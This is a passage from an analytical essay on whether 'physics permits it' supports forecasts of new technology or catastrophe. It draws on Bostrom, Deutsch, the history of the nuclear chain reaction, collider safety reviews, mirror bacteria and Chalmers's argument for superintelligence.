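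Clarke's law probably also owes some of its appeal to selective memory. People remember the scientists who wrongly said that heavier-than-air machines would never fly, but rarely those who correctly told inventors that their perpetual motion machines wouldn't work.

A broader version of Clarke's law holds that people who expect change have a better record than people who don't. George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what actually happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions of no change did about as well as predictions of change. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of new technology were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, which is a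 reason for caution about forecasts of catastrophe. The study doesn't test Clarke's law directly, because a person can expect no change without thinking change impossible. But if expert doubt usually meant that something was about to happen, predictions of no change should have done noticeably worse than the others.

### Claims that everything possible will be achieved

Some writers have proposed a premise general enough to cover every X. Bostrom's version, the technological completion conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

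He explains the idea by comparing research to pouring sand into a box. The space in the box is all the capabilities that technology could provide, and the sand is research effort. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. A neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve elsewhere, until a tiny effort is enough.

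Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so hard to reach that it stays out of reach however long people try. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues. He also allows that research might one day stop, in which case the conjecture would not apply. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* restates it without the words "important basic", so that it covers every technological capability that physics allows. This broader version is much harder to believe, since it includes every pointless machine that anyone could build.

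Even if the conjecture is true and applies to the city on the sea floor, that alone doesn't justify a serious credence that the city will exist by 2100. Suppose the chance of someone building it is one in ten thousand every year, for as long as civilisation lasts. The chance that it gets built is above 99 percent over fifty thousand years, but only about 0.7 percent by 2100, and it doesn't reach 50 percent for almost seven thousand years.

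The conjecture also does not specify the order in which capabilities arrive, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. If humanity eventually obtains every important capability, it will have the means of both attack and defence, but whether an attack succeeds may depend on which came first. Bostrom says the results of obtaining all these capabilities may depend on the order of development, on laws and cultures, and on chance, and that people may never use a capability they have.

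The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces. He argues that every transformation of physical objects is either forbidden by a law of nature or "achievable given the right knowledge". For example, air and water can turn into trees, but this happens only where the necessary knowledge is present, in this case in the trees' genes.

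He argues that if technology could never achieve some transformation, no matter what anybody knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature. He holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. He concludes that a law of nature would forbid the transformation, so anything the laws of nature permit can be achieved with the right knowledge.

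Someone could resist this by denying that every regularity has an explanation. A more common complaint is that the claim is empty. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that "problems may be solved if we know how" is a tautology, and replies that the claim has content because it denies that there are any barriers to knowledge. That seems fair, since the claim would be false if physics allowed some kind of machine that no one could ever learn to make.

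Deutsch's claim may well be true, but accepting it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether anyone will build X. The question becomes whether anyone will acquire the knowledge needed to build X and then use it, which the laws of physics don't determine either. Deutsch allows that people can fail to acquire knowledge, and Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity* summarises him as saying that this is why we fail to solve problems. According to Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity*, he also distinguishes prediction, which rests on present knowledge, from prophecy, which overlooks the knowledge that people have yet to create. A forecast that someone will have learned how to build X by 2060 looks a lot like prophecy in this sense.

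Something that physics permits can still be very unlikely, as an example in Deutsch's *Constructor Theory* (2012) shows. The paper proposes to rewrite physics in terms of which tasks are possible, where a task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. A "constructor" is anything that brings about a transformation and remains able to do it again, such as a factory or a catalyst. Deutsch points out that even without a factory, the parts of a car assemble themselves at a very low rate, because random molecular motion jostles them. They rust much faster, so a car is overwhelmingly unlikely to appear without a suitable constructor. Physics permits the car in either case, but it becomes probable only once somebody has built a factory.

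The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), describes obstacles that could keep even a superintelligence from achieving something physics permits. Some discoveries may be hard to think of, just as some mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. Others need resources as well as intelligence. Physicists had to build an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson. Others need experiments because they depend on accidents of history. Nobody could work out from a perfect theory of physics that human cells use DNA, because that depends on how life happened to evolve.

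Nielsen, who is himself worried about superintelligence, separates two questions. The first is whether there are "recipes for ruin", instructions that are cheap to carry out and would let one person destroy the world. He treats this as a question about physics and present technology. The second is whether a superintelligence could discover such a recipe, and he writes that the answer is by no means obvious. His intuition is that such recipes exist and that a near-future superintelligence could find them, but he notes that a compelling story about such a thing need not be true.

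Neither Bostrom's conjecture nor Deutsch's claim supplies a date, so proponents need another source for one. Bostrom observes that some well-known predicted dates have kept moving later. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good expected an explosion of machine intelligence before 2000. In 1993, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005, Kurzweil expected it by 2045. The predicted arrival had receded by roughly a year per year. This pattern doesn't show that later forecasts are wrong, since they may rest on better evidence. In 2023, Nielsen thought superintelligence could plausibly arrive in anything from a few years to a few decades, barring disasters and major changes in attitude, and his reasons concerned the AI systems of the time.

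### Many routes

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers need only one design to work. A proponent can turn this into a calculation. Suppose there are twenty ways of achieving X, each with a 5 percent chance of working. If they are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, and the chance that at least one works is about 64 percent.

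The best of the connecting premises is that catastrophe could happen by many independent routes, because many small chances can validly combine into a large one. But this premise needs an estimate of the chance of each route, and physics doesn't provide one. With 20 routes, a 1 percent chance for each gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, while a tenth of a percent for each gives 2 percent.

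The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose all twenty routes to the sea-floor city require a government willing to spend a trillion dollars on it, and the chance that such a government exists is 10 percent. Without one, every route fails, so the chance that the city gets built is at most 10 percent, however many routes there are.

Each route can still have a 5 percent chance on average, if its chance is 50 percent with the money and zero without it. Someone who estimates the routes one at a time will get the same figure for each as before, and won't notice that the chance of at least one succeeding has dropped from 64 percent to 10 percent.

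The two cases also differ in what failure teaches. Suppose that engineers try ten of the routes and none works:

| How the twenty routes are related | Chance that at least one works | Chance that one of the remaining ten works after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5 percent each | 64 percent | 40 percent |
| All need one thing that is 10 percent likely; each has an even chance if it is there | 10 percent | about 0.01 percent |

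If the routes are independent, ten failures don't change the chances of the other ten. But if the routes share a requirement, ten failures in a row are strong evidence that the requirement isn't met, because about half of the routes should have worked if it were.

A shared requirement can also be met later. Early aircraft designers had no engine that was light enough for its power, so most of their plans were hopeless. Once petrol engines existed, the prospects of many designs improved together. Two centuries of failure without such an engine were a poor guide to what would happen once someone made one.

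So when a proponent says there are many routes to X, we should ask what all of them require. In Bostrom's conjecture, they all require that research continue. Every route to a takeover by an AI system requires that some system attempt it, whether or not people direct it to.

Each additional requirement for a catastrophe lowers its probability, just as each additional independent route raises it. Nielsen lists four things that might save humanity from recipes for ruin. The recipes may not exist, superintelligent systems may be unable to find them, safeguards may stop people from getting them out of those systems, or nobody may be both willing and able to use one. This kind of catastrophe happens only if all four protections fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is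 about 41 percent. Nielsen strongly doubts all four, so his own estimate would presumably be closer to 41 percent. Someone who trusted even one of them completely would put the risk from such recipes at zero.

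## How a known mechanism differs from permission by physics

Nielsen's list of four protections divides one vague danger into four questions, but a figure of 50 or 80 percent for each is still a guess. A forecaster can do better by finding out how each step would work. A mechanism is a step-by-step account of how a result would come about, specific enough that its quantities can be calculated or measured. Physics allows loose parts to jostle themselves into a car, but nobody can base a plan on that, whereas an engineer who knows the layout of an assembly line can work out how many cars the factory will make each day.

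### What a mechanism contains

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing condition. One of their examples is a nerve cell passing a signal to its neighbour. The first cell releases molecules that drift across the gap, attach to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. In a complete description, each stage produces the next. An account with a missing stage is only a sketch. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins was a sketch in this sense. It included a source of energy and a place for the assembly, but no step that would put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in the right order.

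An account without gaps can still be false. Machamer and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how something possibly works from descriptions of how it plausibly or actually works. In one of their examples, the physicist George Gamow proposed in 1954 that amino acids line up by fitting into holes of different shapes along the DNA molecule. James Watson moved the holes to RNA because of evidence that proteins form there. The idea was clear and agreed with what biologists knew. Then comparisons between species showed that their DNA differed greatly, while the RNA in their ribosomes, where most RNA is, was very similar. RNA that similar was unlikely to have holes different enough to make such different proteins.

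This definition doesn't require numbers because it describes how biologists explain things that already happen. A forecaster needs numbers because the same mechanism can operate at vastly different rates, as it would in the alpha decay of polonium-212 and lead-208.

The support for a claim that something can happen comes in four grades:

1. Permitted by physics: no known law forbids it.
2. Found in nature: something already does it, or does something close to it.
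3. Analysed step by step with numbers: someone has worked out how each stage would lead to the next, and whether the quantities are large enough.
4. Demonstrated: someone has done it.

Each grade applies to a specific claim. Fusion bombs have the highest grade, while commercial fusion power stations are supported only by analysis. A high grade doesn't guarantee a high credence, as the fate of nuclear excavation shows.

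### Which scenarios to take seriously

Climate scientists often can't attach trustworthy probabilities to the results of their models, so some philosophers have asked when a scenario, meaning a course of future events, counts as possible in a sense that matters for policy. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, distinguishes verified possibilities, which researchers have shown to be consistent with current scientific understanding, from non-falsified ones, which nobody has shown to be either consistent or inconsistent with it.

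Betz warns against two opposite mistakes. The first is to treat an outcome as impossible because models don't produce it. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on simulations that, in his account, left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range did not show that a higher rise was impossible. The second mistake is to assume that a possible outcome is feasible. In 2011 the conservation group WWF published a scenario in which the world gets all its energy from renewable sources by 2050, and concluded that the goal was achievable. Betz replies that the scenario depends on many favourable assumptions, which policy-makers may be unable to make true.

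The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks "nothing we know excludes it" is too weak a test. On that test, he writes in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), ignorance alone makes a scenario possible. He imagines a six-year-old who wonders whether a neighbour of the same age hacked the family's offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. Nothing the child knows about hacking rules out this story or countless others like it.

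In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), Katzav calls a scenario possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms in the relevant part of the world. Researchers therefore have to show that something like those circumstances and mechanisms could bring the scenario about. Betz's standard is stricter because it requires consistency with everything we know. Katzav objects that no climate study could check that much.

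The claim that no law of physics forbids X falls well short of either standard because, unlike one of Katzav's cases, it identifies no mechanism. In that case, floating ice shelves hold back some of the ice in Antarctica. If warming removes them, it may expose ice cliffs so tall that they collapse and expose further cliffs behind them. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard included this process in a computer model and concluded that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Estimates that left out cliff collapse had reached at most 0.45 metres.

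The earlier studies behind this work assumed that ice cliffs collapse once they are taller than about 90 metres, a figure that came from stationary cliffs. In 2019, Fiona Clerc and colleagues pointed out that cliffs may respond differently if the ice shelf in front of them disappears slowly. They estimated from the break-up of one Antarctic shelf that this takes days to weeks, and at that pace cliffs in their model collapsed only above about 540 metres. Reviewers in 2020 still called the process controversial rather than refuted, but the scenario had lost much of its support. The better estimate of collapse height weakened the scenario because it relied on a specific mechanism, but it would not have affected a claim that physics permits a metre of sea-level rise.

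Betz and Katzav would both hesitate to attach a number to such a scenario. Katzav thinks probabilities drawn from the most complex climate models are unreliable to a degree that nobody can estimate. Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, disagrees, and by Katzav's account argues that a simplified model can still be reliable. Katzav's worry is fair for a precise forecast, but a person deciding how much to spend on a danger needs something finer than "possible", a word that covers both Anna's 0.5 percent for the sea-floor city and Ben's 20 percent. Katzav himself allows that some possibilities are more remote than others. A rough, tentative credence also expresses how remote a possibility is, and evidence can raise or lower it.

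### The chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei store enormous energy, because radioactive atoms release it. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, and each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used vastly more energy than the reactions released.

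On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, discussed atom-splitting experiments at the British Association's meeting in Leicester and dismissed hopes of useful power as "moonshine". The wording that historians usually quote covers only the means and knowledge then available. On that wording he was right, because the known method could not come close to producing useful power. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable report in the Otago Daily Times, included no such limit and reported that experiments had proved the hopes themselves to be moonshine.

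The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013), thought of a different method the same day, 12 September. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, carry no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each round of reactions would be twice the size of the last. Eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

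A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. If the average is 1.1, a thousand neutrons become about two million after eighty rounds. If it is 0.9, fewer than one is left.

The one obvious gap in Szilard's sketch was therefore which element to use. Physics permitted a chain reaction, but he had no evidence that a suitable element existed, and a reasonable estimate of the chance that anyone would achieve a chain reaction within about ten years would have been a few percent. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent.

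That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were reporting that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing a great deal of energy. When the news reached Szilard in January 1939, he cabled the Admiralty and asked it to disregard his letter.

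Yudkowsky and Soares tell the next part of the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another online supplement to their book. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, the leading authority on neutrons, what he thought of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, about 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote. Their account moves quickly from the street corner in 1933 to this exchange in early 1939. By then physicists knew about fission, but they did not yet know how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits.

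Suppose a physicist who has not yet measured the number of neutrons thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is high enough for a chain reaction, and an 80 percent chance that someone will achieve one if it is. Her credence in a chain reaction is 8 percent. A favourable measurement would raise it to 80 percent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to zero. The average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0, or 8 percent, the same as her credence before the measurement. This holds for any test, because if she expected the result to raise her credence on average, she should have raised it already.

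Within weeks, Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia University in New York, Fermi's group at the same university, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris all found that fission releases more than one neutron. Published estimates that spring ranged from about 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the modern figure is about 2.4.

A bomb still looked unlikely. Niels Bohr argued that slow neutrons mainly split a rare form of uranium, uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of the natural metal. Estimates of the ordinary uranium needed for a bomb ran to tonnes, and Bohr doubted that anyone could separate enough of the rare form. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on what would happen if someone did. They calculated that well under a kilogram might be enough. Their calculation relied on a guess at a quantity that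 nobody had measured, and the true figure is tens of kilograms. Their main conclusion still held, because an aircraft can carry that much.

These are rough judgements, apart from Fermi's 10 percent, of how likely each result would have seemed to a well-informed physicist:

| Date | Main unknown | Chain reaction by 1945 | Bomb by 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Whether any element releases two neutrons for one | a few percent | about 1 percent |
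| Mid-December 1938 | The same, after the favourite candidates had failed | below 1 percent | far below 1 percent |
| January 1939 | How many neutrons fission releases | 10 percent | a few percent |
| Spring 1939 | Whether other materials absorb too many of them | above 50 percent | a few percent |
| Spring 1940 | Whether anyone can separate enough uranium-235 | above 50 percent | perhaps 25 percent |
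| December 1942 | Engineering and time | achieved | above 50 percent |

Anyone who makes such a table already knows that a chain reaction proved possible, so the early figures may be too high. Physics permitted a chain reaction at every date. One had even occurred naturally, in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon nearly two billion years ago, but no one knew that until 1972. The credences changed because of failed experiments, an unexpected discovery and a few measurements.

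The American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. That is true of the full-scale attempt with uranium, but it leaves out the years Szilard spent looking for a chain reaction in the wrong elements.

### Two worries that shrank under calculation

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that its heat would ignite the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made enough of them fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody could dismiss this by naming a law, but Hans Bethe soon did a calculation that made it look extremely unlikely. Others at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, re-examined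 the question before the first test in July 1945.

The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the test. Very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the burning can spread only if the gain is larger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses at such temperatures, so they assumed that it does so far more readily than they believed. Even at the worst temperature, the safety factor (the loss divided by the gain) was about 1.6, and heating enough air that much would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned.

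The safety factor of 1.6 was reassuring because it came from assumptions chosen to make the danger look as large as possible. As an engineer's best estimate for a bridge, the same figure would be worrying. It was also a ratio of energies, so getting a probability from it required judging how likely the physicists were to have overlooked something. The report ended by calling for more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis was poor. Weapons designers did overlook something in 1954, when they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave in the Castle Bravo test, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Hundreds of explosions in the atmosphere, some thousands of times larger than the first, have since shown that nuclear weapons do not ignite it.

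Before the calculation, a worried physicist could have said that no known law forbade the burning of the atmosphere. If the calculation is right, conservation of energy forbade it all along, but someone had to put in the numbers to see that.

Physicists at particle colliders faced a danger they couldn't analyse as fully. Under some speculative theories, the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, could create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once, but people worried that one might survive and slowly consume the Earth. Nobody had a tested theory for calculating every step.

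In 2008, John Ellis and four colleagues published a safety review commissioned by CERN, which runs the collider. They relied heavily on cosmic rays, the fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. Some of these collisions are more energetic than any in the collider. The reviewers estimated that cosmic rays had already put the Earth through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand of the collider's full research programmes. If each programme had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet, the Earth would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them all. If the risk were one in a million, its chance of survival would be about 9 in 10, so the Earth's survival alone is weak evidence against risks that small.

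The Earth's record has another weakness as evidence, because nobody would be here to ask the question if the Earth had been destroyed. Stars help with both problems. The Sun has about twelve thousand times the Earth's surface area and has taken correspondingly more hits, and astronomers can see that it and billions of other stars still exist.

The comparison is also imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, dead stars dense enough to stop even fast black holes of the dangerous kinds. Many of these stars have survived far longer than such a black hole would need to consume them. This part of the argument does use a mechanism for how matter slows a black hole down.

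Betz considers the collider presumably safe but finds a fallacy in the safety review. In his reading, the reviewers argued that stable black holes which swallow matter were impossible because no consistent theory describes them, although such a theory may not have occurred to anyone yet. That is a good objection to a list of refuted theories but a weaker one to the cosmic-ray argument, because cosmic rays would have produced the collisions whether or not anyone had a theory of them. The much narrower worry that remains is that an unknown process might depend on something a collider does and nature doesn't.

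### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Most of the large molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, as gloves do, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with every such molecule reversed. No known law of physics would stop it from working. Ordinary bacteria are close to proof that it could, since a reversed cell should run on nearly the same chemistry.

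The group argued that much of an animal's or plant's immune system recognises intruders by the shape of their molecules, and would probably fail to recognise reversed ones. Most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror bacterium could perhaps find enough to live on. If all this is right, such bacteria could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species, including humans.

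The claim that people can build a mirror bacterium and the claim that one would be dangerous have separate support. The scientists thought that building one was probably at least a decade away. Their analysis of the danger had evidence for some steps, including experiments on single mirror-image molecules, but no demonstration of the whole. The weakest step may be whether the bacterium could get enough food, because one that grew very slowly outside the laboratory would be much less of a threat. Researchers can investigate several of the steps without making the organism. The group recommended that nobody try to create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and so stated what would change their minds. Some members had hoped to build mirror cells and gave up the idea, so they accepted the argument despite having reasons to resist it.

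Scientists discussed the question at further meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Much of the disagreement was about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers who make them don't want their present work stopped by a ban on organisms that are still years away. The debate is about particular steps toward a mirror-image cell, which people can list and argue over one at a time.

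### Asking for a mechanism before the invention

A proponent may object that nobody can describe the mechanism of something that hasn't been invented yet. People who insisted on a mechanism in 1933 would have ignored Szilard, even though atomic bombs existed twelve years later.

Szilard is an odd choice for this objection because he had a mechanism with one piece missing. He knew he needed an element that released more neutrons than it absorbed, and that he could look for one by experiment. A better example is H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel *The World Set Free* contained atomic bombs with a mostly imagined mechanism. Wells was right about the bombs, and anyone who had put their chance at zero because no mechanism was known would have been badly wrong.

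An unknown mechanism may turn up, so the chance shouldn't be put at zero. Fission was discovered within days of Szilard's letter to the Admiralty, and Betz's complaint about the collider review is a reason to allow for such surprises. The size of that chance depends on how often such hopes come true, and the famous cases mislead because they are the successes, as with Clarke's law. In the late 1990s the physicist Carl Collins and his colleagues reported that X-rays could trigger the release of energy stored in the nuclei of a form of hafnium. Physics permits such nuclei to hold a great deal of energy, and some people hoped for a new kind of weapon. Other physicists then used much more intense X-rays and found no effect. A layperson would have seen little difference between Collins's idea in 1999 and Szilard's in 1933.

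Nielsen raises a more difficult objection. The best way to convince people that a technology could end humanity would be to describe in detail how it could happen, but a good enough description would itself be dangerous. This limits what anyone can ask for in public. The warning about mirror life comes close to being dangerous in this way but mostly avoids it, because its main steps concern what the organism would do once it existed, and a reader can judge those without learning how to make one.

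Someone who lacks a full mechanism, or can't safely publish it, can still say which piece is missing and what result would make them less confident. Szilard could have done this in 1933. Five years later, the results had counted against his idea, and he wrote to the Admiralty to say so.

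## Superintelligence and the human brain as a proof of possibility

People who argue that superintelligence is possible usually start from something that already exists, the human brain. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent on 1 May 2014 that "there is no physical law precluding particles from being organised in ways" that perform more advanced computations than brains do.

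They added that an explosive transition is possible, and that one can imagine the resulting technology out-inventing human researchers and developing weapons we can't understand. After these claims about what could happen, they compared AI to a message from an alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. Such a message would tell people that the aliens exist and are coming, and roughly when they will arrive. We can't infer the equivalent about superintelligence from the laws of physics.

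The four scientists were also concerned about the pace of the field, citing self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and unprecedented investment. This is a connecting premise, and it would have been just as strong without the argument about particles. They overstated the physics when they wrote that there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved. Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much computing fits in a given space. Their argument needed only the claim that these limits are well above what the brain achieves.

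Russell asked rhetorically what could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. Evidence that physics limits thinking, and that the brain is close to the limit, would show it. The human eye reaches a limit of this kind in dim light, when one of its cells can respond to a single photon. No detector could respond to less, because light doesn't come in smaller amounts. Nobody has found such evidence for thinking, and the brain doesn't look close to a physical limit. Its fastest nerve signals travel at about a hundred metres per second, roughly a million times slower than signals in a cable. Russell was therefore right that the AI100 report gave no grounds for calling superhuman machines probably impossible.

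### Matching, exceeding and outclassing people

"Superintelligence is possible" can stand for three claims of very different strength:

- Matching: machines can do intellectual work as well as people.
- Exceeding: machines can do it better than the best people.
- Outclassing: machines can do it so much better that people could not compete with them.

The brain is an existence proof for the matching claim. It is a closer one than the fish was for the sea-floor city, because brains do the kind of work the machines would have to do. The matching claim therefore counts as "found in nature" on the grades of support.

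Proponents can partly explain how AI could exceed human ability. Suppose a program works as well as a good engineer. Running it on faster chips makes it think faster, and copying it takes minutes, while training another human engineer takes more than twenty years. If the program runs ten times as fast as a person, a thousand copies can do the work of ten thousand engineers, as long as the work divides into separate pieces. But this argument assumes a program that matches a person, and the numbers are uncertain. Signals travel faster in a chip than in a nerve, but a computer might need so many operations to do what one nerve cell does that the whole program runs more slowly than a brain.

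Nothing in nature shows that the outclassing claim is true of people, because nothing in nature outclasses them. The closest we have is an analogy with chimpanzees. Russell points out that they probably have better short-term memory than humans, for example in recalling strings of digits, yet they survive only because we allow it. This shows that a difference in intelligence between species can be decisive, but not that a similar gap above us is possible. Humans also got their advantage from language, large numbers and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and one unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee.

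### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply the missing steps. He defined AI as artificial intelligence of at least average human level, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Within centuries, AI will exist.
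2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, give or take an extra one.

Chalmers qualifies all four statements with the words "absent defeaters", meaning roughly that nothing such as a war or a ban stops the work.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for AI, both starting from the brain. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would behave intelligently. This argument holds up against critics such as Penrose, who denies that the brain is an ordinary computer but accepts that it is a mechanical system, because engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.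 Chalmers notes that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Its success on Earth is weak evidence against this, for the same reason that the Earth's survival was weak evidence about colliders. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who looks back at evolution lives on such a planet.

The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since having better sex doesn't make the resulting children more intelligent. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either. But software is usually easy to improve, and so are the learning procedures used to train systems, so Chalmers expects at least one route to AI to be extendible.

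The last step needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent, and each successor designs another:

| Size of each percentage gain compared with the one before | Intelligence after 10 generations | Intelligence after 50 generations |
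|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 times the start | 117 times the start |
| Nine tenths | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Half | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

As in a chain reaction, a modest difference in one ratio determines whether the process runs away or dies out. Physicists could measure the neutrons released by fission within weeks of learning about fission, but in 2010 nobody could measure this ratio. Chalmers thought the gains might grow, since small differences in ability between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He also admitted that the answer depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Gains that are steady on one scale will almost certainly shrink on another, so the argument needs a scale that agrees with ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent.

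### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for IEET, a technology think tank, that "absent defeaters" means absent anything that may get in the way. If so, the conclusion would be almost empty, because anything will happen if nothing stops it.

In Chalmers's paper, a defeater is something that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire, or active prevention. Diminishing returns don't count as a defeater. If they set in too early, one of the argument's premises is false and the argument fails.

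The clause is ambiguous, since Chalmers allows in a footnote that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity. This ambiguity affects most of Anna's doubts about the city on the sea floor. If lack of money is a defeater, "there will be such a city before long, absent defeaters" may well be true, even though her credence that anyone will build it by 2100 is 0.5 percent.

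The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) observes that we therefore have to estimate the chance of defeaters separately to get a credence in superintelligence from Chalmers's conclusion. Someone who is 70 percent sure of the argument, and who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that nothing will prevent or deter people from building superintelligence, should have a credence of 28 percent. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might block such research, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because it would fear another country getting there first. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, but he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

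The condition that nothing prevents superintelligence is less of a weakness for people who warn about it, because they want it prevented. A government deciding whether to prevent something needs to know how likely it is if nobody does.

### Which claim the skeptics hit

The bluntest objection is that there is no evidence that superintelligence is possible. This is wrong about matching human intelligence, since the brain is evidence that it can be done, and about exceeding people at particular tasks, which calculators have done for decades. The objection is fair when applied to the claim that machines could outclass human intelligence, for which proponents have had to rely on analogy and on arguments like Chalmers's.

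The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different doubt in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018). Humans might not be intelligent enough to build an artificial intelligence at our own level. He wrote that everyone would be amazed to see a robot dolphin that living dolphins had designed and built, and that our position may be the same. This is an objection to feasibility, since the right arrangement of atoms could exist even if we were unable to find it. The main reply is that builders don't always need to understand what they build. Evolution produced the human brain without any understanding, and engineers now train AI systems whose inner workings they can explain only in part.

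Brooks leaned towards a simpler view, that human-level AI is just very hard and will take hundreds of years. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists first detected them in 2015, well after lasers and computers were in wide use. In another essay Brooks argues that nobody can estimate the difficulty of human-level AI without knowing what technology it will use. Two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. On a planet four times as wide as the Earth, such rockets might never have been powerful enough to get people into space, even though physics would still permit space travel.

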